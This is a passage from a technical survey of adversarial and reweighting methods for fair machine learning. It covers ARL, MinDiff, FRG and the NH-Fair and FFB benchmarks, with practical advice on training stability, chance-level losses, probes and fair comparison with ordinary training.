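Chakrabarti argues that ARL may miss some subgroups because the pattern of errors changes during training, and proposes a more cautious method called Sure. As Wang and colleagues describe it, Sure sorts examples into bins by their internal representation, finds the bin with the highest error, and merges it with its neighbours so that the region is large enough. If the region's error rate is high enough to be statistically significant, every example in it gets more weight, including those classified correctly. If no region qualifies, training continues with equal weights. This keeps random fluctuations from changing the weights, but like ARL, Sure can't guarantee fairness for any particular demographic group.

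Wang and colleagues also cover Blind Pareto Fairness. Like DRO, it protects every group above a minimum size, but it avoids harming better-off groups when doing so helps nobody. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) proposes another reweighting scheme for trainers who know only a minimum group size, and justifies that setting on privacy grounds.

When the protected attribute is available, reweighting can target specific groups. *FAIR* (Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues, 2020) combines adversarial debiasing with a learned function that weights the examples. The weights also indicate how fair or unfair individual examples are. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) instead assigns one weight to each group, as in the game that ARL started from. It sets the weights to reduce whichever measure of unfairness the user selects, rather than always favoring the group with the highest loss.

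To cope with noisy labels, *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) reweights examples without an adversary. Each weight depends on the predictor's score for the recorded label, its highest score for any label, and three adjustable parameters. After each training batch, the method updates those parameters on a batch of validation data to lower the weighted loss, whereas ARL's adversary raises it. On Adult, overall accuracy rose from 85.4 to 85.7 percent, and the gap in true positive rates between women and men shrank from 5.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The parity gap between them fell only from 17.1 to 16.3 points. Some gaps by race widened. Among the 94 American Indians in the test set, the true positive rate went from 3 points above that of white people to 11 points below.

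ARL is still a common baseline for methods that don't use the protected attribute. For example, *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) reports that a method that uses correlations between protected and unprotected attributes outperformed ARL on a dataset of face photographs.

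## Keeping the two models in balance and checking the result

Adversarial debiasing and ARL both train two models with opposing goals, which Zhang and colleagues call "hard to get right and often touchy". With the wrong settings, their runs quickly diverged. Bias can also remain after a run that ends smoothly, so a team has to check the finished predictor as well as the training process.

### Settings for the training loop

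Taking one adversary step per predictor step requires the least computation, but the adversary may fall behind as the predictor changes. Extra adversary steps bring its guesses closer to the best possible, so its gradient shows more accurately where the predictor leaks group information. Luo and colleagues use one to ten steps because training an adversary from scratch after every predictor update would take too long.

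Too many adversary steps can also do harm. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, the guide to adversarial debiasing in an open-source fairness library, warns that gradients can shrink when the adversary trains too well compared with the predictor. With cross-entropy, the gradient the adversary passes back for each person is proportional to the probability it gives the wrong group. That probability is 0.5 when the adversary gives both groups equal probability, but only 0.01 when it gives the right group 99 percent. The predictor therefore gets the weakest correction when its output reveals the most about group membership.

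Many teams train the predictor alone first. AllenNLP's *adversarial_bias_mitigator*, a tool for language models, starts from a pretrained predictor, which gives the adversary realistic scores to learn from and also serves as an ERM baseline. AllenNLP also recommends small initial parameters for the adversary, so that the predictor doesn't adapt to a poor adversary. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) pretrains both models separately, then adjusts the adversary's weight automatically during joint training. Training the adversary first doesn't always help. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained the adversary for several passes through the data before it influenced the main model, and found no improvement over simpler changes.

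ARL has less need for pretraining. An untrained predictor has nearly the same loss on every example, so the adversary has few high-loss examples to upweight. If the adversary's initial parameters are small, all the example weights start close to 2 and training begins much like ERM.

For learning rates, AllenNLP recommends low values for both models, and a higher one for the adversary if the predictor hides the attribute too well. Zhang and colleagues got stuck in local minima with fixed settings, so they changed two of them as training went on. At step $t$ they used

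$$\alpha_t = \sqrt{t}, \qquad \eta_t \propto \frac{1}{t}, \qquad \text{so that} \quad \alpha_t\,\eta_t \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}} \to 0$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the push against the adversary and $\eta$ is the predictor's learning rate. Between step 100 and step 10,000, $\alpha$ grows from 10 to 100, the learning rate falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, and their product falls to a tenth. Fairness counts for more and more relative to the task, while the predictor's steps become small enough for it to settle. They trained with Adam, which largely cancels changes in the size of the gradient, so the growing $\alpha$ probably changed the direction of each step more than its length.

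Fairlearn recommends a similar schedule. Its worked example on Adult sets $\alpha$ to $0.3\sqrt{t}$ and multiplies both learning rates by 0.995 after every step. The rates fall below 1 percent of their starting value after about 920 of roughly 3,050 steps, so the models hardly change during the last two thirds of training. The accompanying text describes an update every ten steps, which would lower the rates far more slowly.

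An adversary that receives only the predictor's score can be small. In Fairlearn's example, the adversary has three hidden units and the predictor has 200. The guide also reports that networks with one hidden layer were easier to train than deeper ones on some tabular datasets. When the adversary receives the output of a hidden layer instead, no adversary size is reliably best, as Elazar and Goldberg's experiments below show.

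Batch size matters most when a group is small. High-earning women make up 3.6 percent of the Adult test set. At that rate, a random batch of 32 contains one of them on average and none 31 percent of the time, so an adversary for equalized odds often learns nothing about them from a step. A batch of 128 contains none only 1 percent of the time. Sampling each group separately also solves the problem. TensorFlow's *min diff data preparation* adds batches of 32 women and 32 men to a main batch of 128. In ARL, the batch size also caps the weights, at $1 + n$ for a batch of $n$. Lahoti and colleagues tried batch sizes from 32 to 512.

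An earlier training step may give a better model than the last one, so Fairlearn advises users to check the predictor on validation data every few iterations. Its example stops training once the parity gap is below 0.03, accuracy is above 80 percent, and between 1 and 99 percent of predictions are positive. But the example runs these checks on the test set. A team should use separate validation data, because choosing when to stop based on the test set can make the final result look better than it would on new people.

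The Fairlearn example never met its stopping rule. It ended with an accuracy of 80.1 percent and a parity gap of 0.127, which Fairlearn presents as a clear improvement on the default settings. The default run predicted a high income for 2 percent of women and 52 percent of men, a far wider gap than the 8 and 25 percent that Zhang and colleagues' classifier gave without any debiasing. But the tuned run reversed the gap instead of closing it, predicting a high income for 26 percent of women and 13 percent of men. Logging each group's rate separately reveals such a reversal, which an absolute difference hides.

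### Failures and their signs in the logs

| Failure | Signs | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Losses swing ever more widely or parameters keep growing | Lower both learning rates and the adversary's weight |
| Collapse to a constant prediction | Nearly everyone gets the same decision, and the adversary is at chance | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the adversary's weight |
| Adversary too weak | The adversary is at chance from the start, but the groups' validation results still differ | Freeze the predictor and train the adversary alone, then enlarge it if it still learns nothing |
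| ARL weights settle on mislabelled examples | The same isolated examples keep very high weights, and the worst group's validation AUC does not rise | Check those labels by hand and use a simpler adversary |

Setting the adversary's weight too high can reduce both accuracy and fairness. In *When Popularity Fails* (2026), which debiases a recommender system, training was stable with a weight of 0.001. At 0.01, accuracy fell, and a score for how fairly items were exposed to users dropped from 0.612 to 0.573. At 0.1, training became unstable and accuracy fell further. Suitable weights vary widely between systems. Elazar and Goldberg used 1 by default, and on one of their tasks the main model stopped learning only when they raised the weight to 5.

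A collapsed predictor can look like a success because a constant prediction satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but the collapse shows in the task loss. On the Adult test set, 23.6 percent of people are high earners, so a predictor that gives everyone a score of 0.236 has a loss of 0.547. It is also 76.4 percent accurate, because it classifies everyone as a low earner. Values close to these suggest that the predictor has stopped using the features.

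Mislabelled examples are harder to spot in ARL. A correctly labelled example from a neglected group should lose weight as the predictor learns to classify that group, but a mislabelled one tends to keep its high loss until the predictor memorises the wrong label. If the wrong labels cluster in one region, a histogram of the weights won't reveal them, so the team has to check a sample of labels from the region with the highest weights.

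### Calculating the chance-level loss

To interpret the adversary's loss, a team needs to know what loss it would have without any information from the predictor. For demographic parity, this is the entropy of the group shares $p_k$:

$$H(A) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

*Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a September 2026 audit of knowledge-tracing models (the ones that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly), uses this calculation. One of its test sets contains 2,061 men and 1,904 women, or shares of 0.520 and 0.480. The chance-level loss is therefore

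$$-0.520 \ln 0.520 - 0.480 \ln 0.480 = 0.692$$

The chance-level loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ for two groups of equal size and lower for unequal groups. The audit reports a chance level of 0.536 for predicting whether students in its other dataset are eligible for free school meals. A loss of 0.60 is therefore worse than chance on that task, although it would be better than chance if the groups were equal.

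The group shares used to calculate the chance-level loss must be counted the same way as the measured loss, either by student or by prediction. For free school meals, the audit's test set gives a chance-level loss of 0.563 if each student counts once and 0.522 if each prediction does. Neither equals the reported 0.536, which may come from the training data. Both differences are larger than 0.005, and the audit treats a loss that close to chance as a sign that little group information remains.

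For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the chance level is $H(A \mid Y)$. This is the entropy of $A$ among people with each label, averaged with weights proportional to group size. On the Adult test set, it is 0.612, compared with 0.636 for demographic parity. An equalized-odds adversary with a loss of 0.612 may have learned nothing from the score, although comparing its loss with 0.636 would suggest that it had.

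The loss changes so little with unfairness that a tolerance of 0.005 could miss a parity gap of about 8 percentage points on the Adult dataset, even with the best possible adversary. The adversary may also perform no better than chance because it is weak or because its training has lagged behind the predictor's.

### Fresh probes on held-out data

Elazar and Goldberg demonstrated this problem with tweets. A network predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, and an adversary tried to guess the author's race from the network's internal representation. The race labels were inferred from language and location. The two groups were equally common, so chance was 50 percent. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0 percent of the time. They then froze the network and trained a new model, or probe, with the adversary's architecture on the same data, and it was right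 56.0 percent of the time. On 166,000 new tweets, its accuracy was 59.7 percent, not far below the 64.5 percent that a probe reached on a network trained without an adversary.

These margins can matter. If a later classifier used the probe's predictions as its decisions, its parity gap would be twice the probe's accuracy, minus 1. That is 0.12 at 56.0 percent accuracy and 0.19 at 59.7 percent.

Probes also recovered race from held-out parts of the training data, so memorisation doesn't explain the failure. A more likely cause is that the network kept changing during training, so its adversary never had time to learn any one version, whereas the probe was trained on a fixed network. Elazar and Goldberg also found that words that revealed the author's demographic group tended to be rarer, and suggest that these words received too few updates.

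They then tried to strengthen the adversary. The table shows how many percentage points a probe's accuracy was above or below 50 percent, without distinguishing the two, because a probe that is consistently wrong also reveals the group.

| Training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| One adversary, 300 hidden units | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| One adversary, 5,000 hidden units | 6.2 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
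| One adversary, 8,000 hidden units | 7.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| One adversary with triple weight | 10.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Five adversaries | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Larger adversaries reduced the leak of gender information but not of race information, and they left more information about age than training without an adversary. Five adversaries with different random starts reduced the leak for all three attributes, but accuracy on the main task stayed at chance for the first five passes. With ten adversaries, the network couldn't learn the main task. In another test, where sentiment was correlated with race, enlarging the single adversary raised the leak from 10.6 points to between 13.8 and 19.4.

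Parikh and colleagues' X-ray study, described earlier, found a similar leak with its probes. A useful test goes as follows:

1. Freeze the predictor and run it on people whom neither model saw in training. Split these people into two sets, keeping all of a person's records together.
2. Train several probes on one set, including a simple model, a copy of the adversary and something more flexible. Use several random starts.
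3. Measure the probes' AUC or loss on the other set. For equalized odds, train and test separately within each true label, since a probe could otherwise guess the group from the label.
4. Repeat with randomly shuffled group labels to see how far chance results vary, and with the ERM model to confirm that the probes can find group information where it exists.
5. Measure the fairness gap itself, with a confidence interval. A probe on a hidden layer may find information that the final score never uses.

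A probe that predicts the protected attribute proves that information about it remains, but if the probe fails, the attribute might still be predictable with a different kind of model or more data.

### The 2026 knowledge-tracing audit

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested four neural architectures on two datasets, Eedi (15.9 million mathematics answers from 118,971 students) and OULAD (166,875 assessment submissions from 19,822 Open University students). The researchers trained each architecture in three ways: normally, with fixed weights for each combination of group and label, and with an adversary attached through gradient reversal. They also planted a bias in synthetic data and confirmed that their analysis could detect it.

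Their main measure was ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. An ABROCA of 0 means the model ranks right and wrong answers equally well in both groups. ABROCA tends to be too high in small samples, so the researchers resampled students to get confidence intervals and shuffled group labels to see what values chance alone would produce.

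Under ordinary training, all four models predicted answers less well for Eedi students eligible for free school meals than for other Eedi students, with an ABROCA of 0.018 to 0.023. On OULAD, they predicted results less well for women than for men. The table gives each architecture's ABROCA for gender on OULAD, with overall AUC in brackets.

| Training | DKT | DKVMN | SAKT | AKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
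| Ordinary | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.841) | 0.015 (0.839) | 0.019 (0.839) |
| Reweighted | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.841) | 0.015 (0.839) | 0.020 (0.838) |
| Adversarial, strength 0.1 | 0.018 (0.839) | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.014 (0.838) | 0.018 (0.838) |
| Adversarial, strength 0.3 | 0.020 (0.839) | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.015 (0.838) | 0.017 (0.839) |
| Adversarial, strength 1 | 0.018 (0.838) | 0.018 (0.839) | 0.017 (0.837) | 0.004 (0.711) |

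Reweighting and adversarial training changed almost nothing, except that adversarial training at full strength nearly eliminated the gap for AKT and lowered its AUC by 13 points. That reduction in the gap was not statistically significant ($p = 0.20$) because the degraded model's results were so noisy. On Eedi, both methods left the gap for free school meals essentially unchanged in every architecture.

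The researchers checked whether the adversary was working. At full strength, its loss was within 0.005 of chance in every run. At a strength of 0.1, the DKT adversary's loss reached 0.666, below the chance level of 0.692, so it could learn. The AKT adversary's loss stayed at chance even then, so the check is much weaker for that model. The researchers conclude that the hidden features carry little group information that the adversary could recover, and suggest that the remaining gap comes from noisy labels or uneven coverage of the groups.

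That conclusion relies on the adversary trained alongside the model, which Elazar and Goldberg found to be untrustworthy evidence. Fresh probes would have tested it better. The choice of measure may also explain part of the null result. In the audit, adversarial training was meant to make group independent of the features, and reweighting was meant to make it independent of the label. Neither was designed to directly make predictions equally accurate in both groups, which ABROCA measures. The audit is good evidence that these methods don't repair unequal accuracy, and weaker evidence about their effect on demographic parity.

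The result for gender also depends on how the audit defines a correct answer on OULAD. The main analysis required a score of at least 70. With a cutoff of 60, none of the four models had a significant gender gap.

### Why Google replaced the adversary with a penalty

In 2019, Beutel, Chen and colleagues, in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, described a Google classifier that flags items for breaking a product policy. With a linear model, the false positive rate for one user group was 2.62 times that for everyone else, after an adjustment for how difficult the items were to judge. A neural network reduced the ratio to 1.44, and an adversary on its last hidden layer reduced it to 1.04. The adversary had worked, but its training was unstable and hard to repeat reliably. The team replaced it with a penalty on the correlation between score and group among items that did not break the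 policy:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda\,\big|\,\text{Corr}(\text{score},\, A \mid Y = 0)\,\big|$$

The ratio was then 1.05, almost the same, and training was much more stable. Prost and Beutel (2020) later explained the decision more fully in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*. Adversarial training had too often produced useless models, which slowed product teams down and made new teams reluctant to try it.

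Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, named the approach MinDiff and improved the penalty. Like a linear adversary, the correlation penalty can guarantee only equal average scores. The new penalty, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the whole distributions. For scores $a_1, \dots, a_m$ in one group and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ in the other,

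$$\text{MMD} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(a_i, a_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(a_i, b_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(b_i, b_j), \qquad k(u,v) = e^{-(u-v)^2/l^2}$$

The function $k$ is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and $l$ sets how quickly it falls. MMD is large when scores are closer to others in their own group than to scores in the other group. In the earlier example, everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9. The averages are equal, so the correlation is 0. With $l = 0.1$, the three terms are about 1, 0 and 0.5, so the MMD is 1.5, compared with 0 for identical distributions.

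On the Adult dataset, Prost and colleagues started with an accuracy of 84.5 percent and a gap in false positive rates of 0.12. MMD brought the gap below 0.01 while keeping accuracy above 83 percent. The correlation penalty couldn't get the gap below 0.02, and at its highest weights accuracy fell to about 65 percent. In a production classifier, the false positive ratio was 5.22 with the correlation penalty and 2.82 with MMD.

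Other researchers report similar problems with adversaries. *BLIND* (2022), which removes bias from language models without demographic data, dropped adversarial training as a baseline because it was too unstable. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, adversarial debiasing left an average parity gap of 16.3 percentage points on Adult, with a standard deviation of 7.5. Two penalties left gaps of 1.3 and 2.1 points, with standard deviations of about 1. The paper proposes one of those penalties, so its adversary may have been tuned less, but such a large spread is still a good reason not to judge an adversarial method by a single run. *FairITR* keeps its adversary and adds a covariance penalty as a safeguard.

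A penalty also makes progress easier to judge, because it measures the difference between the groups directly. An adversary's loss can rise either because the predictor has become fairer or because the adversary has become worse. *Towards Practical Non-Adversarial Distribution Matching* (2023) replaces LAFTR's adversary with such a penalty and finds that it tracks the parity gap well.

MinDiff still requires group labels, though only for a sample. TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements* reports good results with 5,000 examples from the disadvantaged group and 5,000 others. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) examines a weakness of MinDiff in large models. If a model fits every training label perfectly, all training examples with the same label get the same score and the penalty falls to zero, even though error rates may still differ between groups on new people.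 An equalized-odds adversary would face the same problem, since the training scores would add no information beyond the labels. Early stopping can help by ending training before the fit becomes perfect.

### Confidence limits from a separate adversary

In FRG, Luo and colleagues' 2025 method, a separate adversary tests the finished encoder. The user chooses the largest acceptable parity gap, $\varepsilon$, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, $\delta$. FRG returns the encoder only if the upper confidence limit on the gap is at most $\varepsilon$.

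In their experiments, Luo and colleagues reserved 10 percent of the training data for this test. While FRG trains the encoder on the rest, it repeatedly estimates whether the encoder would pass. These estimates reuse the training data, which makes the encoder look fairer than it is, so FRG can inflate its estimate of the gap to compensate. In the final test, FRG pairs people from the two groups and calculates the confidence interval from the differences between the adversary's guesses.

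The adversary's guesses stand in for the decisions of the most unfair classifier that anyone could build on the representation. Luo and colleagues prove that a classifier's parity gap equals the absolute covariance between its decisions and the group variable, divided by the variance of the group variable. The most unfair classifier is therefore the one whose decisions covary most with the group.

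The size of the reserved sample limits how strict $\varepsilon$ can be. If there are 1,000 pairs, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the adversary guesses at random, the true gap is zero but the margin of error is about $1.645 \times \sqrt{0.5/1000} = 0.037$. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.04, the strictest that Luo and colleagues tried on Adult, would leave almost no room for a real gap or an unlucky sample.

In tests on 20 random training sets from each of three datasets, with $\delta = 0.1$, FRG stayed within $\varepsilon$ at least 90 percent of the time and returned a model at least 90 percent of the time. Most of the six competing methods, including LAFTR, often exceeded $\varepsilon$ on the test data, even when they had met it on the validation data. However, twenty runs are a rough test of a 90 percent guarantee, because a method with a true success rate of 80 percent would still succeed in at least 18 of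 20 runs about a fifth of the time.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The data must be independent draws from the population the model will be used on, so the guarantee can fail if that population changes. The sample must be large enough for the averages to follow a bell curve. The separate adversary must be the best possible one, which training can only approximate.

A user can also invalidate the guarantee by testing another encoder after one fails. When $\delta$ is 0.1, each unfair encoder has up to a 10 percent chance of passing. If a team tested ten unfair encoders on independent samples, the chance of at least one passing could reach 65 percent. FRG therefore tests only one encoder and stops, whatever the result.

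## Measuring accuracy against well-tuned ordinary training

The accuracy loss from a fairness method is the accuracy of an ERM model minus that of the model the method produces. A poorly trained ERM model makes this loss look small, or even like a gain. Zhang and colleagues' 1.5-point loss on Adult, for example, is the difference between one ordinary model and one debiased model, and either model's accuracy might have been different with other settings or another random start.

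Figures from different papers are even harder to compare. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) collected the accuracies that five papers had reported for Adult and German credit data. The Adult figures differed by up to 17 percentage points, which *FFB* attributes to how researchers prepared and split the data. To estimate how much accuracy a fairness method loses, the same people therefore need to train both it and the ordinary model on the same split.

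### What a fair comparison needs

ERM should get as much tuning as the method under test. For their benchmark NH-Fair, described in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained ERM with four optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates. On HAM10000, a set of skin images that the model classifies as benign or malignant, ERM's AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 86.5 with Adam and 88.4 with stochastic gradient descent, while LAFTR's was 86.7. A researcher who had tried ERM only with Adam would have concluded that LAFTR was slightly better, although ERM trained with stochastic gradient descent outperformed it.

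The choice of optimiser changed ERM's results more than batch size or network depth did in 23 of 35 cases, which covered seven datasets and five measures of accuracy and fairness. A team with little time should therefore vary the optimiser and learning rate first. Giving ERM and LAFTR the same number of trials doesn't guarantee that they are tuned equally well, because LAFTR has two extra settings, the weights on its classification loss and its fairness loss, so the trials cover its options more thinly.

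The researchers should also decide before training how they will choose the final model, because a search produces many candidates and different rules can select different ones. Suppose ERM produced both models from the first section, one with accuracies of 95 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B, and the other with 92 and 85 percent. Choosing by average accuracy gives the first model (91.5 against 91.3 percent), while choosing by worst-group accuracy gives the second. If a researcher chooses the ERM model by average accuracy and the fairness method's model by worst-group accuracy, the method can get credit for a 25-point improvement that ERM had also achieved.

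Tan and colleagues choose their ERM model by its distance to an ideal point at which each group has the best accuracy that any candidate achieved for it:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{\sum_a \big(\text{acc}_a^{\text{best}} - \text{acc}_a(h)\big)^2}$$

In the example, the ideal point is 95 percent for A and 85 percent for B. The first model is 25 points from it and the second is only 3, so the rule selects the second.

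For every other method, they compare each group's accuracy with its accuracy under the chosen ERM model. If any candidates improve accuracy for both groups, they choose the one with the smallest gap between the groups. If there are none, they choose the one with the smallest gap among those that improve accuracy for the worse-off group but reduce it for the other. If there are none of those either, they choose the model closest to ERM among those that reduce accuracy for both groups. They never choose a model that improves accuracy for the better-off group and reduces it for the worse-off one.

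These rules can change the winner. GroupDRO is a method that gives more weight to whichever known group has the higher loss, much like the game from which Lahoti and colleagues derived ARL. On HAM10000 its AUC compares with ERM's as follows:

| Selection rule | ERM, overall | GroupDRO, overall | ERM, worst group | GroupDRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall AUC | 88.27 | 88.96 | 83.61 | 85.23 |
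| Tan and colleagues' rules | 88.35 | 87.66 | 84.67 | 83.98 |

GroupDRO does better than ERM on both measures under the first rule and worse on both under the second. (ERM's overall AUC is slightly lower under the rule meant to maximise it because models are selected on validation data and the table gives test results.) The second row also uses a different rule for each method. The rule for ERM favours models that perform well in both groups, while the rule for GroupDRO can favour a model that performs worse but has a smaller gap between groups.

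Repeated runs are needed to tell whether a difference between methods is larger than chance. On HAM10000, whose test set has about 1,000 images, about 140 of them malignant, ERM's AUC had a standard deviation of 1.8 points over five runs. With that much variation and five runs per method, two methods' average AUCs must differ by about 2.6 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

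A comparison should include each group's accuracy and the fairness measure that the method targets. Otherwise, a method that changed almost nothing would appear to achieve fairness without losing accuracy.

### LAFTR and ERM on seven image datasets

NH-Fair's main comparison, published in February 2026, covers ERM and 13 other methods, including LAFTR but not ARL. Six of its seven datasets contain images of people or their skin. The seventh, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background substitutes for a protected attribute.

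Every method started from the same pretrained 18-layer ResNet. For each method and dataset, Tan and colleagues searched 100 to 200 combinations of optimiser (Adam or stochastic gradient descent), learning rate, weight decay and the method's own settings, then averaged five runs. Each cell below gives the results for ERM, LAFTR and RandAugment, a data-augmentation method discussed later. The first two result columns show AUC for the two medical datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, and accuracy for the rest.

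| Dataset | Task | Groups | Overall | Worst group | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair | Women, men | 86.57 / 86.55 / 86.72 | 83.76 / 83.67 / 83.89 | 32.8 / 33.1 / 32.6 |
| UTKFace | Gender | White, non-white | 92.75 / 93.17 / 93.19 | 91.78 / 92.05 / 92.19 | 5.5 / 4.6 / 5.2 |
| FairFace | Ethnicity (seven classes) | Women, men | 66.76 / 66.44 / 68.37 | 66.34 / 65.60 / 67.69 | 2.4 / 3.1 / 2.5 |
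| Facet | Visible face | Women, men | 67.55 / 70.74 / 67.83 | 64.25 / 68.60 / 64.94 | 4.6 / 5.0 / 4.1 |
| HAM10000 | Malignant lesion | Younger, older | 88.35 / 86.71 / 89.09 | 84.67 / 81.68 / 84.67 | 17.8 / 9.0 / 15.3 |
| Fitz17k | Malignant lesion | Lighter, darker skin | 89.74 / 90.95 / 91.29 | 88.39 / 89.67 / 90.15 | 5.5 / 5.5 / 5.5 |
| Waterbirds | Species | Land, water | 85.63 / 85.72 / 86.09 | 84.20 / 83.94 / 84.52 | 22.3 / 22.5 / 22.8 |

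LAFTR's overall score is higher than ERM's on four datasets and lower on three. None of the seven differences is clearly larger than chance, given the published standard deviations. LAFTR's 1.2-point lead on Fitz17k is the closest to significance ($p \approx 0.05$), but it depends on the optimiser. In the separate optimiser study, ERM reached 91.4 on Fitz17k with either AdamW or Adagrad, two optimisers that the main search did not include. LAFTR might also have scored higher with them.

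The largest difference, on Facet, is probably due to chance. LAFTR's accuracy there has a standard deviation of 7.5 points, compared with 0.4 for ERM. Four runs at about 67.4 percent and one at about 84 would produce the published average and spread, and the worst-group figures fit this pattern. If the runs split this way, LAFTR usually did no better than ERM on Facet, and one run scored far above any other method's average.

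LAFTR also had little effect on fairness. Its parity gap was within a point of ERM's on six of the seven datasets. The exception was HAM10000, where LAFTR cut the gap from 17.8 to 9.0 points but also had its largest losses, 1.6 points of AUC overall and 3.0 points in the worst group. Even these losses could be due to chance. But skin cancer is more common in older people, so some loss is expected when a method pushes their rate of positive predictions towards that of younger people.

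The benchmark doesn't measure how much accuracy strong adversarial debiasing loses, because the search limited the weight on LAFTR's fairness loss to between 0.1 and 1, and the selection rule favors models that harm neither group. Other methods moved much further from ERM. For example, MCDP, which adds a penalty for group differences to the loss, cut CelebA's parity gap from 32.8 to 6.9 points, and accuracy fell from 86.6 to 80.3 percent. To compare an adversary with such a penalty, a team should tune both to the same parity gap and then compare their accuracy.

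Some of LAFTR's apparent successes also disappeared on new data. The pattern of gains and losses relative to ERM was the same on validation and test data for only three of the seven chosen models, one per dataset. On the test data, LAFTR helped both groups on three datasets and harmed both on one. On the other three, it helped the better-off group and harmed the worse-off one, which the selection rule was supposed to prevent.

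### What the significance tests can detect

Tan and colleagues conclude that most fairness methods do not significantly outperform a carefully tuned ERM model. They ran a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. They followed it with a Nemenyi test, which compares the methods in pairs. For $k$ methods and $N$ datasets, two average ranks differ significantly if they are at least this far apart:

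$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The tests cover 13 methods, including ERM, and exclude one that cannot handle FairFace's seven classes. At the usual 5 percent level, $q$ is about 3.31 for 13 methods, so with seven datasets the critical difference is 6.9 places.

Based on the published scores, the average ranks for overall performance are 3.0 for RandAugment, 5.0 for LAFTR and 6.1 for ERM. For worst-group performance, they are 3.3, 6.1 and 6.0. The differences are all well below the 6.9 places needed for significance. Even a method that came first on every dataset, with an average rank of 1, would be only 5.1 places ahead of ERM on overall performance, so no method could have beaten ERM significantly on that measure.

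The lack of significant differences is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equivalent, and the scores are more informative. On CelebA, the largest dataset, LAFTR's average is 0.02 points below ERM's, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 for each, so any real difference in accuracy there must be small.

### Data augmentation as a rival

RandAugment was the most consistent method in the benchmark. It makes the training images more varied by applying random changes, such as rotations and shifts, and it uses no group labels. Tan and colleagues left out colour changes because they could alter skin tone.

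RandAugment raised overall performance on all seven datasets and worst-group performance on six, with a tie on HAM10000. The worst-group gains range from 0.1 points on CelebA to 1.8 on Fitz17k, and several are smaller than the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues say the method improves both fairness and accuracy. This is true under max-min fairness, but the accuracy or AUC gap between groups widened by up to 0.9 points on five of the seven datasets because the better-off group gained slightly more.

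Teams that work with images and want better results for the worst-off group should try augmentation before an adversarial method. This advice doesn't apply directly to loan applications or exam records, because they have no equivalent of rotating a photograph.

Under Tan and colleagues' selection rules, GroupDRO had a lower worst-group score than ERM on five of the seven datasets, even though it uses group labels and trains directly to reduce the worst group's loss.

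Fairness methods look better on Waterbirds than on the other datasets. Retraining only the network's last layer on data with equal numbers from each group raised accuracy by 4.2 points on Waterbirds but by no more than 0.3 on any dataset of people. Tan and colleagues suspect that a misleading background is easier to correct for than differences between groups of people, and they advise against relying on datasets like Waterbirds to evaluate fairness.

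### Earlier results for adversarial debiasing

FFB (Fair Fairness Benchmark) reported less favorable results for adversarial debiasing in 2023. Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments, mostly on tabular and image data, and trained their adversary with gradient reversal. When they plotted accuracy against fairness, the results for the adversary on the classifier's output showed no clear pattern. For most other methods, a larger fairness weight usually gave a fairer model, but the adversary's weight gave little control over the outcome. LAFTR, however, had the steadiest fairness results during training of any method they tested.

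HSIC, a penalty on the statistical dependence between predictions and group, gave the best trade-off. It did especially well on tabular data and less well on images. For text, Han and colleagues compared three penalty methods on a dataset of toxic comments, but their trade-off results do not include an adversary.

They also checked whether ERM was reliably unfair on each dataset before trying to correct it. On Adult, ERM's parity gap between women and men averaged 16.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7 over ten different splits. On the German credit data, the gap was 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a method could appear to halve it by luck. A team would benefit from making the same check on its own data before trying to correct a gap.

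A better-known result in favor of adversaries comes from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). The paper measured how much a model's predictions revealed about the gender of the person shown, using COCO, where the model names the objects in a picture, and imSitu, where it names the activity. On COCO, a separate model correctly guessed gender from an ordinary network's predictions 70.5 percent of the time.

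Some of that is unavoidable because certain objects really do appear more often with women or with men. To find out how much, the researchers took the true labels and added random errors until they were as inaccurate as the network's predictions. Gender was then predictable 60.5 percent of the time. They call the difference of 9.9 points bias amplification. An adversary on the last convolutional layer reduced it to 4.6:

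| | Bias amplification, before and after | F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 9.93 → 4.57 | 53.75 → 52.54 |
| imSitu | 20.47 → 6.63 | 40.11 → 37.85 |

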